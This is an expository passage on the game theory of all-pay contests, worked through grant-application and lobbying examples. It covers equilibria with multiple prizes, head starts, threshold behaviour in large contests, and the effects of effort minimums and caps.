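For x below 1, this would make S_A greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability. A therefore always works at least one day, and S_A equals 1 there. The conditions for B and C then give S_B = (5 − x)/5 and S_C = (5 − x)/8. These agree with the other solution at x = 1, where S_B is 0.8 and S_C is 0.5. At x = 0, S_B is 1 but S_C is 5/8, so C makes no effort with probability 3/8.

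If B works for just a few minutes, B wins a prize only if C is idle, because A always works for at least a day. B values a prize at 8 and must get a payoff of 3 from those few minutes, so C must be idle with probability 3/8. A would do worse by working for less than a day. Half a day would bring A 4.4 on average, and doing nothing would bring 3.75, compared with 5 for any effort between one day and five.

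| Applicant | Valuation | Range of effort | Average effort | Chance of a grant | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 to 5 | 3.67 | 0.867 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 0 to 5 | 3.03 | 0.754 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 0 to 5, with no effort 3/8 of the time | 1.90 | 0.379 | 0 |

Nobody works for more than the threshold of 5 days, not even A, who would give up 10 days for a grant. A works for less than 3 days in 29 per cent of contests.

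C gets a grant in 38 per cent of contests despite having the lowest valuation, so the revenue shortcut of the previous section does not work here. An auction in which the two highest bidders pay the highest losing bid would always give the grants to A and B and would raise 2 × 5 = 10 days, but total effort in the contest is only 8.6 days.

Siegel's (2008) *Constructing Equilibria in All-Pay Contests with Applications to Competitions with Conditional Investments* connects the two games by having losers spend only a fraction of the effort they bid, while winners spend all of it. For example, a firm might build a cheap prototype and pay for full production only if it wins the contract. The average payoffs stay at 5, 3 and 0 for any positive fraction, but as the fraction approaches zero, A and B win almost every time and total effort spent approaches 10 days.

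A more valuable prize can also leave contestants worse off. If a change in the grants raised the three valuations to 11, 9 and 7, the threshold would rise to 7, and the payoffs of A and B would fall to 4 and 2. A and B would each value winning one day more, but C's larger gain would raise the threshold by two days.

*Competition over More Than One Prize* (Clark and Riis, 1998) gives the general solution for several equal prizes and different valuations. Clark and Riis had in mind employers who must pay everyone in the same job the same wage, as Norwegian universities broadly do with lecturers, but can reward the hardest workers with paid leave, a holiday or a promotion. They also claimed that the equilibrium is unique. Siegel found a mistake in their proof and supplied a correct one, which holds as long as nobody shares the marginal contestant's valuation. If each contestant has their own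 cost curve, the range of efforts a contestant uses may have gaps. For such contests, *Asymmetric Contests with Conditional Investments* (Siegel, 2010) gives an algorithm that builds the equilibrium upwards from zero effort, working out at each level which contestants are active.

### Who takes part

D, who values a grant at 4 days, makes no effort. At any given effort, C has to beat at least one of A and B to get a grant. D has to beat at least two of A, B and C, so D's chance cannot be better than C's. C breaks even at every effort up to 5 days, so x days of work give C a chance of x/5. D's payoff is therefore at most 4·x/5 − x, which is negative for any positive x.

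The same reasoning applies to any contest with ordered costs, meaning that the marginal contestant can reach every level of quality at a lower cost, relative to their valuation, than anyone ranked lower. At most k + 1 contestants then take part. With 10,000 applicants, 3,000 grants and distinct valuations known to all, only 3,001 people would put in any effort. If valuations were private, everyone with a positive valuation would put in at least a little. In a contest this large, though, efforts would be almost the same in both cases, because the random part of effort nearly vanishes.

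Siegel (2012), in *Participation in deterministic contests*, shows that private information is neither necessary nor sufficient for more than k + 1 contestants to take part, so the presence of many active contestants does not imply private information.

One reason it is not necessary is that cost curves can cross, as they do in the lobbying example from the first section. Call the two firms with good lobbyists X and Y and the one with the reputation Z, and let the monopoly be worth 1 to each. Suppose that an influence of 1 costs X 0.8, Y 1 and Z more than 1, while a small amount of influence costs Z almost nothing. Then Y is the marginal contestant, the threshold is an influence of 1, and the payoffs are 0.2 for X and zero for Y and Z.

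Z still takes part in equilibrium, so three firms compete for one prize. Suppose Z stayed out, and the costs of X and Y were proportional to influence. For Y to break even at every level of influence x, X's influence would have to be below x with probability x. For X to get 0.2 at every level, Y's influence would have to be below x with probability 0.2 + 0.8x. Z could then buy an influence of 0.1 and beat both with probability 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.028. If that much influence cost Z less than 0.028, Z would make a profit, which the payoff theorem rules out.

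Z's entry changes how spending is divided among the firms, but not their payoffs or the average total spending of 0.8. By adding a fourth firm, Siegel constructs a contest with two equilibria. X and Y are active in both, joined by Z in one and by the new firm in the other. Each firm's payoff is the same in both equilibria, but total spending can differ.

If Z's reputation is strong enough, nobody spends anything. Suppose Z can reach, without spending, a level of influence that would cost X at least 1 and Y at least as much as X. Z then wins without effort, and fixed efforts are stable because neither X nor Y can profitably overtake Z.

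### Head starts

Z's free influence is a head start, an advantage that rivals must make up before they have any chance of winning. Siegel (2010), in *Head Starts in Contests*, solves contests in which this is the only difference between contestants. Suppose that A, B and C now all value a grant at 10 days, but the panel gives credit for earlier work. A's earlier work counts for 8.4 days, B's for 5 days and C's for nothing. The score that decides the contest is this credit plus new effort.

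C's reach is a score of 10, which is therefore the threshold. A could get there with 1.6 days of new work and B with 5, so the payoffs are 8.4, 5 and 0. Siegel's formulas give these equilibrium strategies:

- A does no new work 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise works for up to 1.6 days.
- B does nothing half of the time, works for up to one day 10 per cent of the time, and works for between 3.4 and 5 days the remaining 40 per cent.
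- C also does nothing half of the time. C works for between 5 and 6 days 10 per cent of the time, and for between 8.4 and 10 days 40 per cent of the time.

When B and C work the smaller amounts, their scores lie between 5 and 6, which is too low to beat A, so they compete only for the other grant. Siegel compares this range to a minor league. The major league is the range above A's head start, where all three compete for both grants.

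If A's credit is 7 days instead of 8.4, the minor league disappears. A and B each do no new work 40 per cent of the time. C does nothing half of the time and otherwise works for at least 7.5 days, because a moderate effort has little point against two strong rivals with similar head starts. These are the only two patterns with two prizes, but there are five with three prizes and 14 with four. When contestants differ only in valuation, there is always just one pattern.

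A head start also has the opposite effect on effort from a higher valuation. In the example with a credit of 8.4 days, A works for 0.4 days on average, B for 1.8 and C for 4.3, while their chances of a grant are 88, 68 and 43 per cent. Siegel proves that contestants with larger head starts always win at least as often and never work more on average, whereas contestants with higher valuations win more often because they work more. An observer could not tell from win rates alone which kind of advantage the strongest applicants had, but records of their hours would help. Siegel (2014), in *Asymmetric Contests with Head Starts and Nonmonotonic Costs*, also covers costs that fall over some range, as they may for researchers who enjoy part of the work.

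### When valuations tie

Ties in valuation often produce many equilibria. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, found all of them for contests with one prize. They showed that with three or more identical contestants, there is a continuum of equilibria in which some contestants are only partly active. Hillman and Samet had believed that equilibria among identical contestants differed only in how many stayed out altogether.

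Suppose that three contestants value a single prize at 1. In one equilibrium, all three draw their effort from the distribution function √x. In another, one of them makes no effort half of the time and otherwise chooses an effort above 1/4. The other two compete harder below 1/4, where each uses the distribution 2x, and all three use √x above it. Replacing 1/4 with any other number between 0 and 1 gives another equilibrium, with the probabilities adjusted to match. At 1, the least active contestant drops out completely. In every case, average payoffs are zero and total effort is 1 on average, so the choice of equilibrium makes no difference to an organiser who cares about total effort. In laboratory contests, total effort is often higher than this.

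The choice of equilibrium does matter when one strong contestant faces several equal, weaker ones. If the valuations are 2, 1 and 1, the strong contestant has an expected payoff of 1 and the others zero in every equilibrium, but total effort averages 0.75 if one of the weaker contestants stays out and 0.72 if both follow the same strategy. The strong contestant works hardest on average against a single active rival, and this more than makes up for the idle contestant's missing effort.

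Baye and colleagues apply this to a regulator who decides whether a utility will be run as a monopoly. Several firms want the monopoly profit, and a consumer group opposes them. The group has more at stake than any one firm, because a monopoly would cost consumers more than the profit it would earn. A regulator who pockets the lobbying money as bribes does best if only one firm lobbies against the consumers. A single lobbying firm is also better for society, as long as some of the money is a transfer rather than waste, because the consumer group wins more often against one firm. If all of the lobbying is waste, the expected loss to society equals the monopoly profit, however many firms lobby.

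## Why effort becomes a threshold when contestants are many

Contestants' effort rises smoothly with their valuations when valuations are private, but they choose their effort at random when valuations are public. With thousands of contestants and prizes, this difference almost disappears. In both cases, contestants below a certain valuation make practically no effort, and nearly everyone above it makes about the same effort.

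Here the number of contestants n grows while the share of winners p = k/n stays fixed, so ten applicants for three grants become 100 for 30, and then 10,000 for 3,000. Valuations are private at first and are drawn independently from the distribution F.

### The win probability becomes a step

In a small contest, the share of rivals with a valuation above v varies a good deal from one contest to the next. By the law of large numbers, it settles at 1 − F(v) as n grows. If 1 − F(v) is smaller than p, there are almost always enough prizes to reach somebody with valuation v, and the win probability H(v) tends to 1. If it is larger than p, the prizes almost always run out first, and H(v) tends to 0. The switch happens at the cutoff valuation

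v* = F⁻¹(1 − p),

which a share p of contestants exceed.

The equilibrium effort is b(v) = v·H(v) − ∫₀ᵛ H(z) dz. Below v*, both terms vanish, so effort tends to 0. Above v*, the first term tends to v, and the integral tends to v − v*, the length of the stretch on which H is 1. Hence

b(v) → v − (v − v*) = v*.

If v* is 70 hours, an applicant who values a grant at 75 hours and one who values it at 100 both work for about 70 hours. Their information rents are about 5 and 30 hours. The revenue-equivalence shortcut gives the same result, because in a large contest the critical rival's valuation is almost certainly close to v*.

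### How quickly the step appears

Let valuations again be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, in hundreds of hours. The formula then has a compact form. With F(v) = v, the product v·H′(v) is 1 − p times the density of the k-th highest of n valuations. Adding up from zero gives

b(v) = (1 − p) × Pr(Binomial(n, v) ≥ n − k + 1),

where Binomial(n, v) counts how many of n independent valuations fall below v. The k-th highest of them is below v exactly when at least n − k + 1 are. With a 30 per cent share of winners, efforts are as follows.

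| Valuation | 10 contestants, 3 prizes | 100 contestants, 30 prizes | 1,000 contestants, 300 prizes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The highest possible effort is 70 hours whatever the size of the contest, but effort at intermediate valuations changes as the contest grows. When the number of rivals rises from nine to 99, effort falls from 12 hours to one for an applicant with a valuation of 60 hours and rises from 47 hours to 69 for an applicant with a valuation of 80. At the cutoff, effort tends to half of v* because a contestant there has an even chance of winning.

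Effort rises over a range of valuations whose width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The standard deviation of the k-th highest valuation is about √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.14 for ten contestants, 0.046 for 100 and 0.005 for 10,000. With ten applicants, effort rises from 10% to 90% of its maximum between valuations of 55 and 88 hours. With 100 applicants, the range is 64 to 76 hours, and with 10,000 it is 69.4 to 70.6. For other distributions, the width must be divided by the density of valuations at v*, so effort rises over a wider range when few contestants have valuations near the cutoff.

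The share of applicants on the slope shrinks like 1/√n, but their number still grows like √n. About 12 of 100 applicants are on the slope, 117 of 10,000, and 1,170 of a million.

As the number of applicants grows, total effort changes less than its distribution. In the limit, each winner spends 70 hours on a grant worth 85 hours on average, so rent dissipation is 82 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for ten applicants. But the losers' share of all hours falls from 23 per cent with ten applicants to 8 per cent with 100 and 0.9 per cent with 10,000.

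### Why nobody gains by deviating

On the slope, effort is approximately v*·H(v), so it rises in proportion to the chance of winning. An applicant who works for e hours, with e between 0 and v*, therefore wins with a probability of about e/v*. If v* is 70 hours, each hour of work adds about one seventieth to the chance of winning a grant.

Each hour of effort, up to 70, raises an applicant's chance of a grant by 1/70. An applicant who values a grant at more than 70 hours therefore gains from every added hour until the chance reaches 1 at 70 hours, and gains nothing by going further. An applicant who values a grant at less than 70 hours does best to put in no effort. An applicant who values it at exactly 70 hours is indifferent between all efforts from 0 to 70, since each has an average payoff of zero.

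The common effort must settle at 70 hours, because the number of applicants willing to work that long equals the number of grants only at that level. The cutoff works like a market price, which equates demand with supply. If the common effort were 60 hours, the 40 per cent of applicants with valuations above 60 would compete for enough grants for 30 per cent. A quarter of them would lose, and any of them could avoid that by working a minute longer, so the common effort would rise. If it were 80 hours, only 20 per cent of applicants would be willing to work that long. A third of the grants would go to people who worked less, so nobody would need to work 80 hours.

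Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, build this market-clearing condition into their model. Their contest has a continuum of contestants, so no single one affects the total, and the organiser sets a performance cutoff at which the winners exactly use up the prizes. Luck can also affect performance, as a later section discusses. A contestant's rivals matter only through the cutoff, so a change in their efforts that helps somebody who works for 50 hours cannot hurt somebody who works for 60. Valvassori Bolgè (2026), in *Optimal Large-Contest Design*, uses the same kind of model and finds that a cutoff that exactly exhausts the prizes is the best allocation rule for an organiser who takes efforts as given and cares more about rewarding a better performer than a worse one.

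With finitely many contestants and private valuations, the pure threshold strategy is never an equilibrium, because an active applicant can avoid the tie for a grant by working one extra minute. For someone with a valuation of 80 hours, that minute is worth about 15 hours in the contest with ten applicants and about five hours with 100. With 10,000 applicants it is worth only about half an hour, because the lottery leaves out just 0.6 per cent of those who worked.

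In the actual equilibrium, applicants avoid ties by working slightly different numbers of hours. These differences shrink quickly as the number of applicants grows. With 100 applicants, someone who values a grant at 100 hours works 47 minutes longer than someone who values it at 80. With 1,000 applicants, the gap is far less than a second. The model assumes that the panel can detect even a gap this small.

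### The theorem for large contests

The derivation so far depends on valuations being private and identically distributed. In *Large Contests*, Olszewski and Siegel (2016) proved a more general result that also covers prizes of different sizes. When prizes are equal, it implies that for any small margin ε, if the contest is large enough, then in every equilibrium at least a share 1 − ε of the contestants each behave as in the limit with probability at least 1 − ε. Behaving as in the limit means effort within ε of zero and no prize for those with valuations below v*, and effort within ε of v* and a prize for those above it. With a margin of 0.01 and valuations of up to 100 hours, at least 99 per cent of applicants are at least 99 per cent likely to work within an hour of either 0 or 70.

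Contestants may draw their valuations from different distributions, as long as the draws are independent and the average of these distributions approaches some F with a continuous, positive density. Commonly known valuations are the extreme case in which each contestant's distribution puts all its probability on a single value.

The theorem therefore gives approximate answers for contests that nobody can solve exactly. Suppose that 5,000 established researchers have valuations spread evenly between 50 and 100 hours, 5,000 beginners have valuations spread evenly between 0 and 50, and everyone knows which group each applicant belongs to. The combined valuations are uniform between 0 and 100, so with 3,000 grants the cutoff is again 70 hours. The beginners and the established researchers with valuations below 70 do almost no work, while the other 3,000 work for about 70 hours and get the grants.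 An applicant sometimes beats another with a higher valuation, but only when both valuations are near the cutoff.

As the number of contestants grows, average effort per contestant, including the idle ones, tends to p·v*, or 21 hours in this example. Olszewski and Siegel conclude that the effect of the structure of contestants' private information on total effort shrinks to zero, so in the limit it does not matter whether applicants know each other's valuations exactly, roughly or not at all.

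Risk aversion also stops mattering, because an applicant who puts in 70 hours is almost certain of a grant. The applicant compares v − 70 with zero, and anyone who prefers more to less makes the same choice.

Raising a contestant's valuation can lower total effort in a small contest, but never in a large one. When two contestants with known valuations of 50 hours compete for one prize, their total effort averages 50 hours. If one valuation rises to 100, the total falls to 37.5, because the weaker contestant is discouraged and the stronger one can relax. In a large contest, doubling the valuations of the keenest tenth of applicants leaves v* and everyone's effort unchanged. Higher valuations around the cutoff raise v*. Olszewski and Siegel explain that contestants in a large contest effectively compete only against others with similar valuations, so a much stronger contestant does not discourage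 them.

### Why information stops mattering

The proof, which Olszewski and Siegel (2016) set out in *Supplement to "Large Contests"*, starts from a contestant's percentile rank at a given effort. This rank depends on how many rivals work less, and so on many independent choices. Let δ be a distance from the average rank. By an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding, the probability that the actual rank misses its average by more than δ is less than

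2·exp(−2δ²(n − 1)).

With 10,000 contestants, the probability of a miss of more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand. This bound requires only that rivals choose independently, so it is the same whether they are unpredictable because they randomise or because they have private valuations.

Contestants in a large contest also face nearly the same competition, because any two of them have the same rivals apart from each other. Any contestant can therefore copy another's effort and expect almost the same rank, so the copying argument behind the formula for private valuations works for known valuations too.

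In small contests, whether valuations are private or known, there is no empty range of efforts below the highest effort in use. As the number of contestants grows, some still work for between 0 and 70 hours, but their share shrinks to zero. If a noticeable share worked for between 20 and 30 hours, the rank at 30 hours would be clearly above the rank at 20, so at least one of the two ranks would be well away from the cutoff. If 20 hours were almost certain to lose, the people working that long would stop. If 30 hours were almost certain to win, nobody would work for 70.

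### Half as many prizes as contestants

A 2013 draft of *Large Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2013) uses the example of a contest with known valuations and half as many prizes as contestants. With n contestants, the valuations are 100/n hours, 200/n hours and so on up to 100 hours. The cutoff is a valuation of 50 hours. As n grows, effort approaches zero for contestants below the cutoff and 50 hours for those above it.

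Clark and Riis had already solved this contest exactly, and their solution looks quite different. The marginal contestant has a valuation of 50 hours, and everyone below makes no effort. Each of the others randomises over a range that ends at 50 hours. The range of the contestant j places above the marginal one begins at

50 × (1 − (v₁/vⱼ)·(v₂/vⱼ)· … ·(vⱼ/vⱼ)),

where v₁ is the valuation one place above the marginal contestant, v₂ the valuation two places above, and so on. Every factor but the last is below 1. The more contestants there are between the marginal one and contestant j, the closer the product is to zero and the closer the range begins to 50.

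Here is what this means for two sizes of contest:

- With 100 contestants, somebody with a valuation of 60 hours works for anything between 27 and 50 hours, and somebody with a valuation of 70 for between 47.5 and 50. About a quarter of all contestants have a range that begins below 49 hours.
- With 10,000 contestants, the range for a valuation of 60 hours has shrunk to practically a single point, 50. Even at a valuation of 52 hours it begins at 49. Only about 2 per cent of contestants have a range that begins lower than that, although they now number about 200.

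The number of contestants who randomise over a wide range therefore grows, but their share of all contestants keeps shrinking. Olszewski and Siegel use this to resolve what they call an apparent discrepancy between the two solutions.

### Contestants near the cutoff

The theorem allows a share ε of the contestants to behave in any way, and when the prizes are equal, these are contestants who value a prize at close to v*. A contestant exactly at the cutoff has two best responses in the limit, no effort and an effort of v*, so the limit alone does not determine which one they choose.

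How contestants near the cutoff behave depends on whether they know each other's valuations. With private valuations and a cutoff of 50 hours, an applicant at the cutoff works for about 25 hours, however large the contest. With known valuations and 10,000 contestants, the marginal contestant, who values a grant at 50 hours, works for more than 49 hours 96 per cent of the time, while the next contestant down, who values it at 49.99 hours, does nothing. Contestants near the cutoff have little at stake. An applicant who values a grant at 51 hours and stays idle gives up a gain worth about one hour.

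Rank also becomes a poor guide to who wins there. In the example with half as many prizes as contestants, efforts from just above 0 to just below 50 hours all have a percentile rank of about one half, the rank at which the prizes run out. As Olszewski and Siegel point out, the same effort may then give some contestants a high chance of a prize and others a low one, even in a very large contest. With known valuations, an active contestant who works for 25 hours wins about half the time, because outworking one other active contestant is enough. A normally idle contestant would have to outwork two active contestants, and would win with 25 hours only about 15 per cent of the time.

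The theorem establishes that a sufficiently large contest size exists for every margin ε, but it gives no formula for that size. The 1/√n rule comes from the exact solution for private valuations.

The result also requires strict single crossing, which means that if a contestant with a low valuation would accept extra effort for a better prize, every contestant with a higher valuation must strictly prefer to do so. The condition fails when all valuations are equal. Suppose 2k + 1 contestants each value a prize at V and compete for k prizes. When k is large, one equilibrium has k + 1 contestants who almost always exert effort close to V and k who exert none. In another, all contestants use the same mixed strategy, which is close to tossing a coin between no effort and an effort of V. In both equilibria, about half of the contestants work close to V and the rest do nothing, but valuation does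 not determine who works.

Olszewski and Siegel (2020) proved a weaker approximation for such cases in *Large contests without single crossing*. It describes the average behaviour of contestants with similar valuations, though any one of them may behave differently. The stronger version holds when each contestant has only one best effort in the limit.

### A fixed number of winners

In all these results, the number of prizes grows with the number of contestants. Other contests have one prize however many people enter. Murto and Välimäki (2017), in *Large All-Pay Auctions with IPV Bidders*, study these contests with independent private valuations (IPV).

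As the number of contestants grows, the effort of a contestant with any given valuation below the maximum tends to zero. When valuations are uniform between 0 and 100 hours, an applicant who values the only grant at 90 hours works for 31 hours against nine rivals and for less than ten seconds against 99. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, bids would approach the bidders' full valuations.

Some contestants must still be working, because expected total effort equals the expected second-highest valuation, which approaches the maximum of 100 hours as the number of contestants grows. The effort comes from the few contestants whose valuations are very close to 100. They make almost no profit on average, so each works for about 100 hours times their chance of winning. It remains to find that chance for the strongest contestant.

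A contestant at percentile F(v) wins with probability F(v)^(n − 1). The percentile of the strongest of n contestants is at most y with probability yⁿ, so that contestant's own estimate of its chance of winning is at most x with probability x^(n/(n − 1)). This tends to x as n grows, so the estimate becomes uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The strongest contestant remains uncertain of winning because it cannot see the rivals' valuations, and in a large field the runner-up is nearly always close behind.

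The highest effort is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 hours, and it stays random no matter how many people enter. The prize may go to someone who worked 10 hours one year and to someone who worked 90 the next. Likewise, the second-highest effort is uniformly distributed between 0 and the highest, the third-highest between 0 and the second-highest, and so on. The average efforts are 50 hours, 25 hours, 12.5 hours and so on, with the j-th highest averaging 1/2^j of the top valuation. They add up to 100 hours, the whole value of the prize. The losers do half of the work on average, whereas with a fixed proportion of winners their share of the total effort shrinks to zero as the number of contestants grows.

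Here a contestant has to beat the strongest rival, and the law of large numbers does not apply to a single rival's valuation. That valuation does become more predictable as the field grows, because it moves closer to 100 hours. But the valuations of the contestants with a serious chance approach 100 at the same rate, so the uncertainty about the strongest rival's valuation stays as large as the differences between theirs. With a fixed share of winners, by contrast, most contestants are far from the cutoff relative to the uncertainty about it.

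Murto and Välimäki also have a formula for k prizes. When the prizes are equal, the average of the j-th highest effort, as a share of the top valuation, is

the sum, for m from 0 to k − 1, of C(j + m − 1, m) / 2^(j + m).

With k prizes and many contestants, the average effort of the contestant with the jth-highest effort, as a share of the top valuation, is the probability that somebody who keeps tossing a fair coin gets j heads before k tails. With three prizes and a top valuation of 100 hours, the three winners work for 87.5, 69 and 50 hours on average, and the next three contestants for 34, 23 and 14. With 100 prizes, the contestant with the 80th-highest effort works for 93 hours on average and the one with the 120th-highest for 9. Relative to the number of winners, effort drops much more sharply with 100 prizes than with three, because the chance element averages out over many prizes.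 A threshold therefore requires many prizes as well as many contestants, and 100 applicants for 30 grants come closer to one than 10,000 applicants for three.

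## Thresholds created by the rules: minimum effort, all-or-nothing effort and caps

A small contest can also have a cutoff if its rules restrict how much effort contestants may choose. The example is again three applicants competing for two grants, with private valuations spread evenly between 0 and 100 hours. If applicants can choose any effort, they work between 0 and 33 hours, and effort rises smoothly with valuation. As before, the formulas are in hundreds of hours.

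### A minimum effort

Suppose that the panel rejects any proposal with less than 37.5 hours of work in it, and keeps any grant that nobody has earned. Applicants with low valuations then stay out. Let v₀ be the valuation at which an applicant is indifferent between staying out and doing the minimum, m. Everyone else who takes part has a higher valuation and works longer, so this applicant gets a grant only if at most one of the two rivals takes part. That happens with probability H(v₀) = 2v₀ − v₀², the chance of being among the two highest valuations. Hence

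v₀·H(v₀) = m.

The left side rises with v₀, so there is only one solution. For m = 0.375 it is v₀ = 0.5, because 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. At a valuation of 50 hours, effort jumps from nothing to 37.5 hours. Above that, outworking a slightly keener rival is worth as much as it was without the minimum, so effort rises at the same rate as before:

b(v) = v² − (2/3)v³ + 5/24.

The applicant with the highest possible valuation works for 54 hours instead of 33. Effort above the cutoff still depends on valuation, so this is not a threshold strategy in the strict sense.

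Total effort rises from 50 hours to 72 on average, although half of all applicants now do nothing. Each of the others works about 21 hours (5/24 of 100) longer than before, which equals the information rent of an applicant with a valuation of 50 when there was no minimum.

In this example, active applicants work longer because they can no longer get a decent chance of a grant for a few hours' work. Their chance of a grant is the same as before, so the explanation differs from the usual intuition for reserve prices and entry fees, given by Sahuguet (2006) in *Caps in asymmetric all-pay auctions with incomplete information*, that excluding people with low valuations makes the rest compete harder.

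To see which applicants are worth excluding, suppose the organiser gives those with valuations near v a slightly better chance of a grant. They work longer in return, in proportion to v. But anyone with a higher valuation could copy them, so everyone above v must keep a little more rent and works a little less. The share of applicants above v is 1 − v, so the net effect on total effort is proportional to v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1. This is negative when v is below 0.5, so total effort is highest when the organiser excludes applicants who value a grant at less than 50 hours. No other minimum does better than a minimum of 37.5 hours.

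The drawback is that, on average, 0.6 of the two grants go unawarded. If the panel instead gave unclaimed grants to idle applicants by lottery, nobody would work. With all three idle, each would have a two-in-three chance of a grant without working, and raising that chance to certainty would be worth only 33 hours even to somebody with a valuation of 100. A minimum below 33 hours would still get some applicants to work under this lottery, but none of them would work longer than they would without a minimum.

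An entry fee equivalent to 37.5 hours selects the same people as the minimum effort. The entry condition is again v₀·H(v₀) = 0.375, so applicants with valuations above 50 enter. Their effort on top of the fee starts at zero and rises to 17 hours, so each entrant's fee and effort add up to the effort they would make under the minimum-effort rule. The organiser benefits if the fee is money or hours spent on the proposal. If it is a form that takes 37.5 hours to fill in, however, total work on proposals falls from 50 hours to 16.

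A minimum also changes how an organiser should divide the prize money. *Allocation of Prizes in Contests with Participation Constraints* (Megidish and Sela, 2013) studies contestants with privately known ability and finds that when the minimum is fairly high, a single prize for the highest effort may not produce the most total effort, or even the highest single effort. Dividing the money equally among everyone who meets the minimum can be a reasonable alternative. Nobody then has a reason to exceed the minimum, so each contestant decides only whether to take part.

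### All-or-nothing effort

Some contests by their nature leave contestants only the choice of whether to enter. Suppose that a complete application takes c hours, an incomplete one is worthless, and extra work does not improve it. If all three contestants apply, the panel draws two winners at random. Anyone who doesn't apply gets nothing.

An applicant's chance of a grant, P, now depends only on how many rivals apply, so it is the same at every valuation. Applying is worthwhile if v·P exceeds c. If it is worthwhile at one valuation, it is worthwhile at every higher one, whatever the rivals do. Single crossing therefore holds, and every best response is a threshold strategy.

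When the cutoff is v, an applicant loses only if both rivals apply, which happens with probability (1 − v)², and the draw then goes against that applicant, which happens one time in three. The cutoff therefore solves

v·(1 − (1 − v)²/3) = c.

If the required effort is 45.8 hours, the threshold is v = 0.5, which is a valuation of 50 hours. Applicants with higher valuations work for 45.8 hours, and the rest do nothing. The equilibrium is exact even with three contestants, because nobody can avoid the lottery by working a minute longer.

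Total effort averages 69 hours under the all-or-nothing rule and 72 under the minimum-effort rule, although the same people take part. The winners can differ only when all three applicants are active, which happens one time in eight. Under the minimum-effort rule, the applicant with the lowest valuation then loses. Under the all-or-nothing rule, any of the three may lose, so a high valuation brings less of an advantage and the organiser can demand less work in return.

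Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023) analysed a similar game in *Crowdsearch*. People decide whether to look for something, such as a software flaw, and one randomly chosen finder receives a prize. The prize is the same for everyone, but each person has a private cost of searching. In every equilibrium, people again follow a threshold strategy, searching only if their costs are low.

They also found that inviting an unlimited number of people does not guarantee success unless some of them can search without effort. Suppose that the prize is worth 100 hours of work, that nobody can search in less than 50 hours, and that every search succeeds. Searching is then worthwhile only for someone with at least an even chance of winning the prize, so the number of searchers cannot keep growing with the crowd. In a very large crowd, about 1.6 people search on average, and one time in five nobody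 does. Inviting more people can make success less likely.

The threshold depends on contestants knowing something private before they pay. Gersbach and colleagues review work on simple contests, including one model in which contestants learn the quality of their submission only after deciding to take part. They all face the same decision with the same information, so they randomise, each taking part with the same probability.

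### A cap on effort

Now suppose applicants can choose any effort up to a maximum of 25 hours. Those with high valuations would like to work longer, so they all work exactly 25 hours. If all three applicants reach the cap, they draw lots. Nobody works slightly less than 25 hours, because a few more minutes would turn a certain loss against applicants at the cap into a tie.

Let v be the valuation of the applicant who is indifferent between joining the others at the cap and working less. Below the cap, this applicant has a grant with probability 1 − (1 − v)². At the cap, the probability is 1 − (1 − v)²/3. The difference, multiplied by the valuation, must equal the extra effort:

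cap − b(v) = (2/3)·v·(1 − v)²,

where b(v) = v² − (2/3)v³ is the effort without a cap. At v = 0.5 the right side is 1/12 and b(v) is 1/6, so the cap is 1/4. Applicants with valuations below 50 hours work exactly as they would without a cap, for up to 17 hours. Those above 50 hours all work for 25. Nobody works for between 17 and 25 hours.

The cutoff is 50 hours under all three rules, but they have quite different effects on effort:

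| Rule | Effort at a valuation of 25 | Effort at 75 | Effort at 100 | Average total effort | Average number of grants awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 5 | 28 | 33 | 50 | 2 |
| Minimum of 37.5 hours | 0 | 49 | 54 | 72 | 1.4 |
| All or nothing, 45.8 hours | 0 | 46 | 46 | 69 | 1.4 |
| Cap of 25 hours | 5 | 25 | 25 | 47 | 2 |

The cap of 25 hours reduces total effort by about three hours. With effort measured in hundreds of hours, the total under a cap of M is (1 − (1 − 3M)²)/2, so lowering the maximum from 33 hours to 30 reduces it by 1 per cent. No applicant is worse off under the cap of 25. Applicants with valuations below 50 are unaffected, one with a valuation of 100 does equally well with and without it, and those in between gain. Together they gain half of the hours saved. The other half is lost because a grant sometimes goes to an applicant who values it less than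 an unsuccessful one does.

### When caps raise total effort

A cap makes the contestants who value the prize most work less and some others work more. Which effect is larger depends on the cost of effort and on how the contestants differ. In *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps*, Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela (2002) proved that with private valuations a cap never raises average effort if the cost of effort is linear or concave, however many contestants there are. A cap can raise average effort if the cost is convex, meaning each hour is harder than the last, and there are enough contestants.

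Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Bid Caps in Contests*, found the same for large contests with many prizes, whether or not contestants know each other's valuations. One of their examples matches the previous section's large contest with half as many prizes as contestants, where effort averages 25 hours per contestant without a cap. A cap of 25 hours lowers the cutoff valuation from 50 hours to 33. Two-thirds of the contestants then work 25 hours each, with a three-in-four chance of winning, and average effort across all contestants falls to 17 hours.

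Suppose instead that every hour after the 25th is four times as exhausting. Without a cap, the winners stop at 31 hours and the average is 15.6 hours. With the cap, the average is still 16.7 hours, so the cap raises total effort, and no contestant is worse off. The keenest contestants benefit from giving up their last, most exhausting hours, while those who join in work only the easier hours.

For any cost curve, a cap reduces the total cost that contestants bear in a large contest. If cost is proportional to effort, total effort falls too. If cost is convex, a cap spreads the work over more people, who together can put in more effort at a lower total cost. In another of Olszewski and Siegel's examples, a quarter of the contestants win and the cost is the square of effort. Any cap between a third and the whole of what winners would exert without one raises total effort, by up to 15 per cent.

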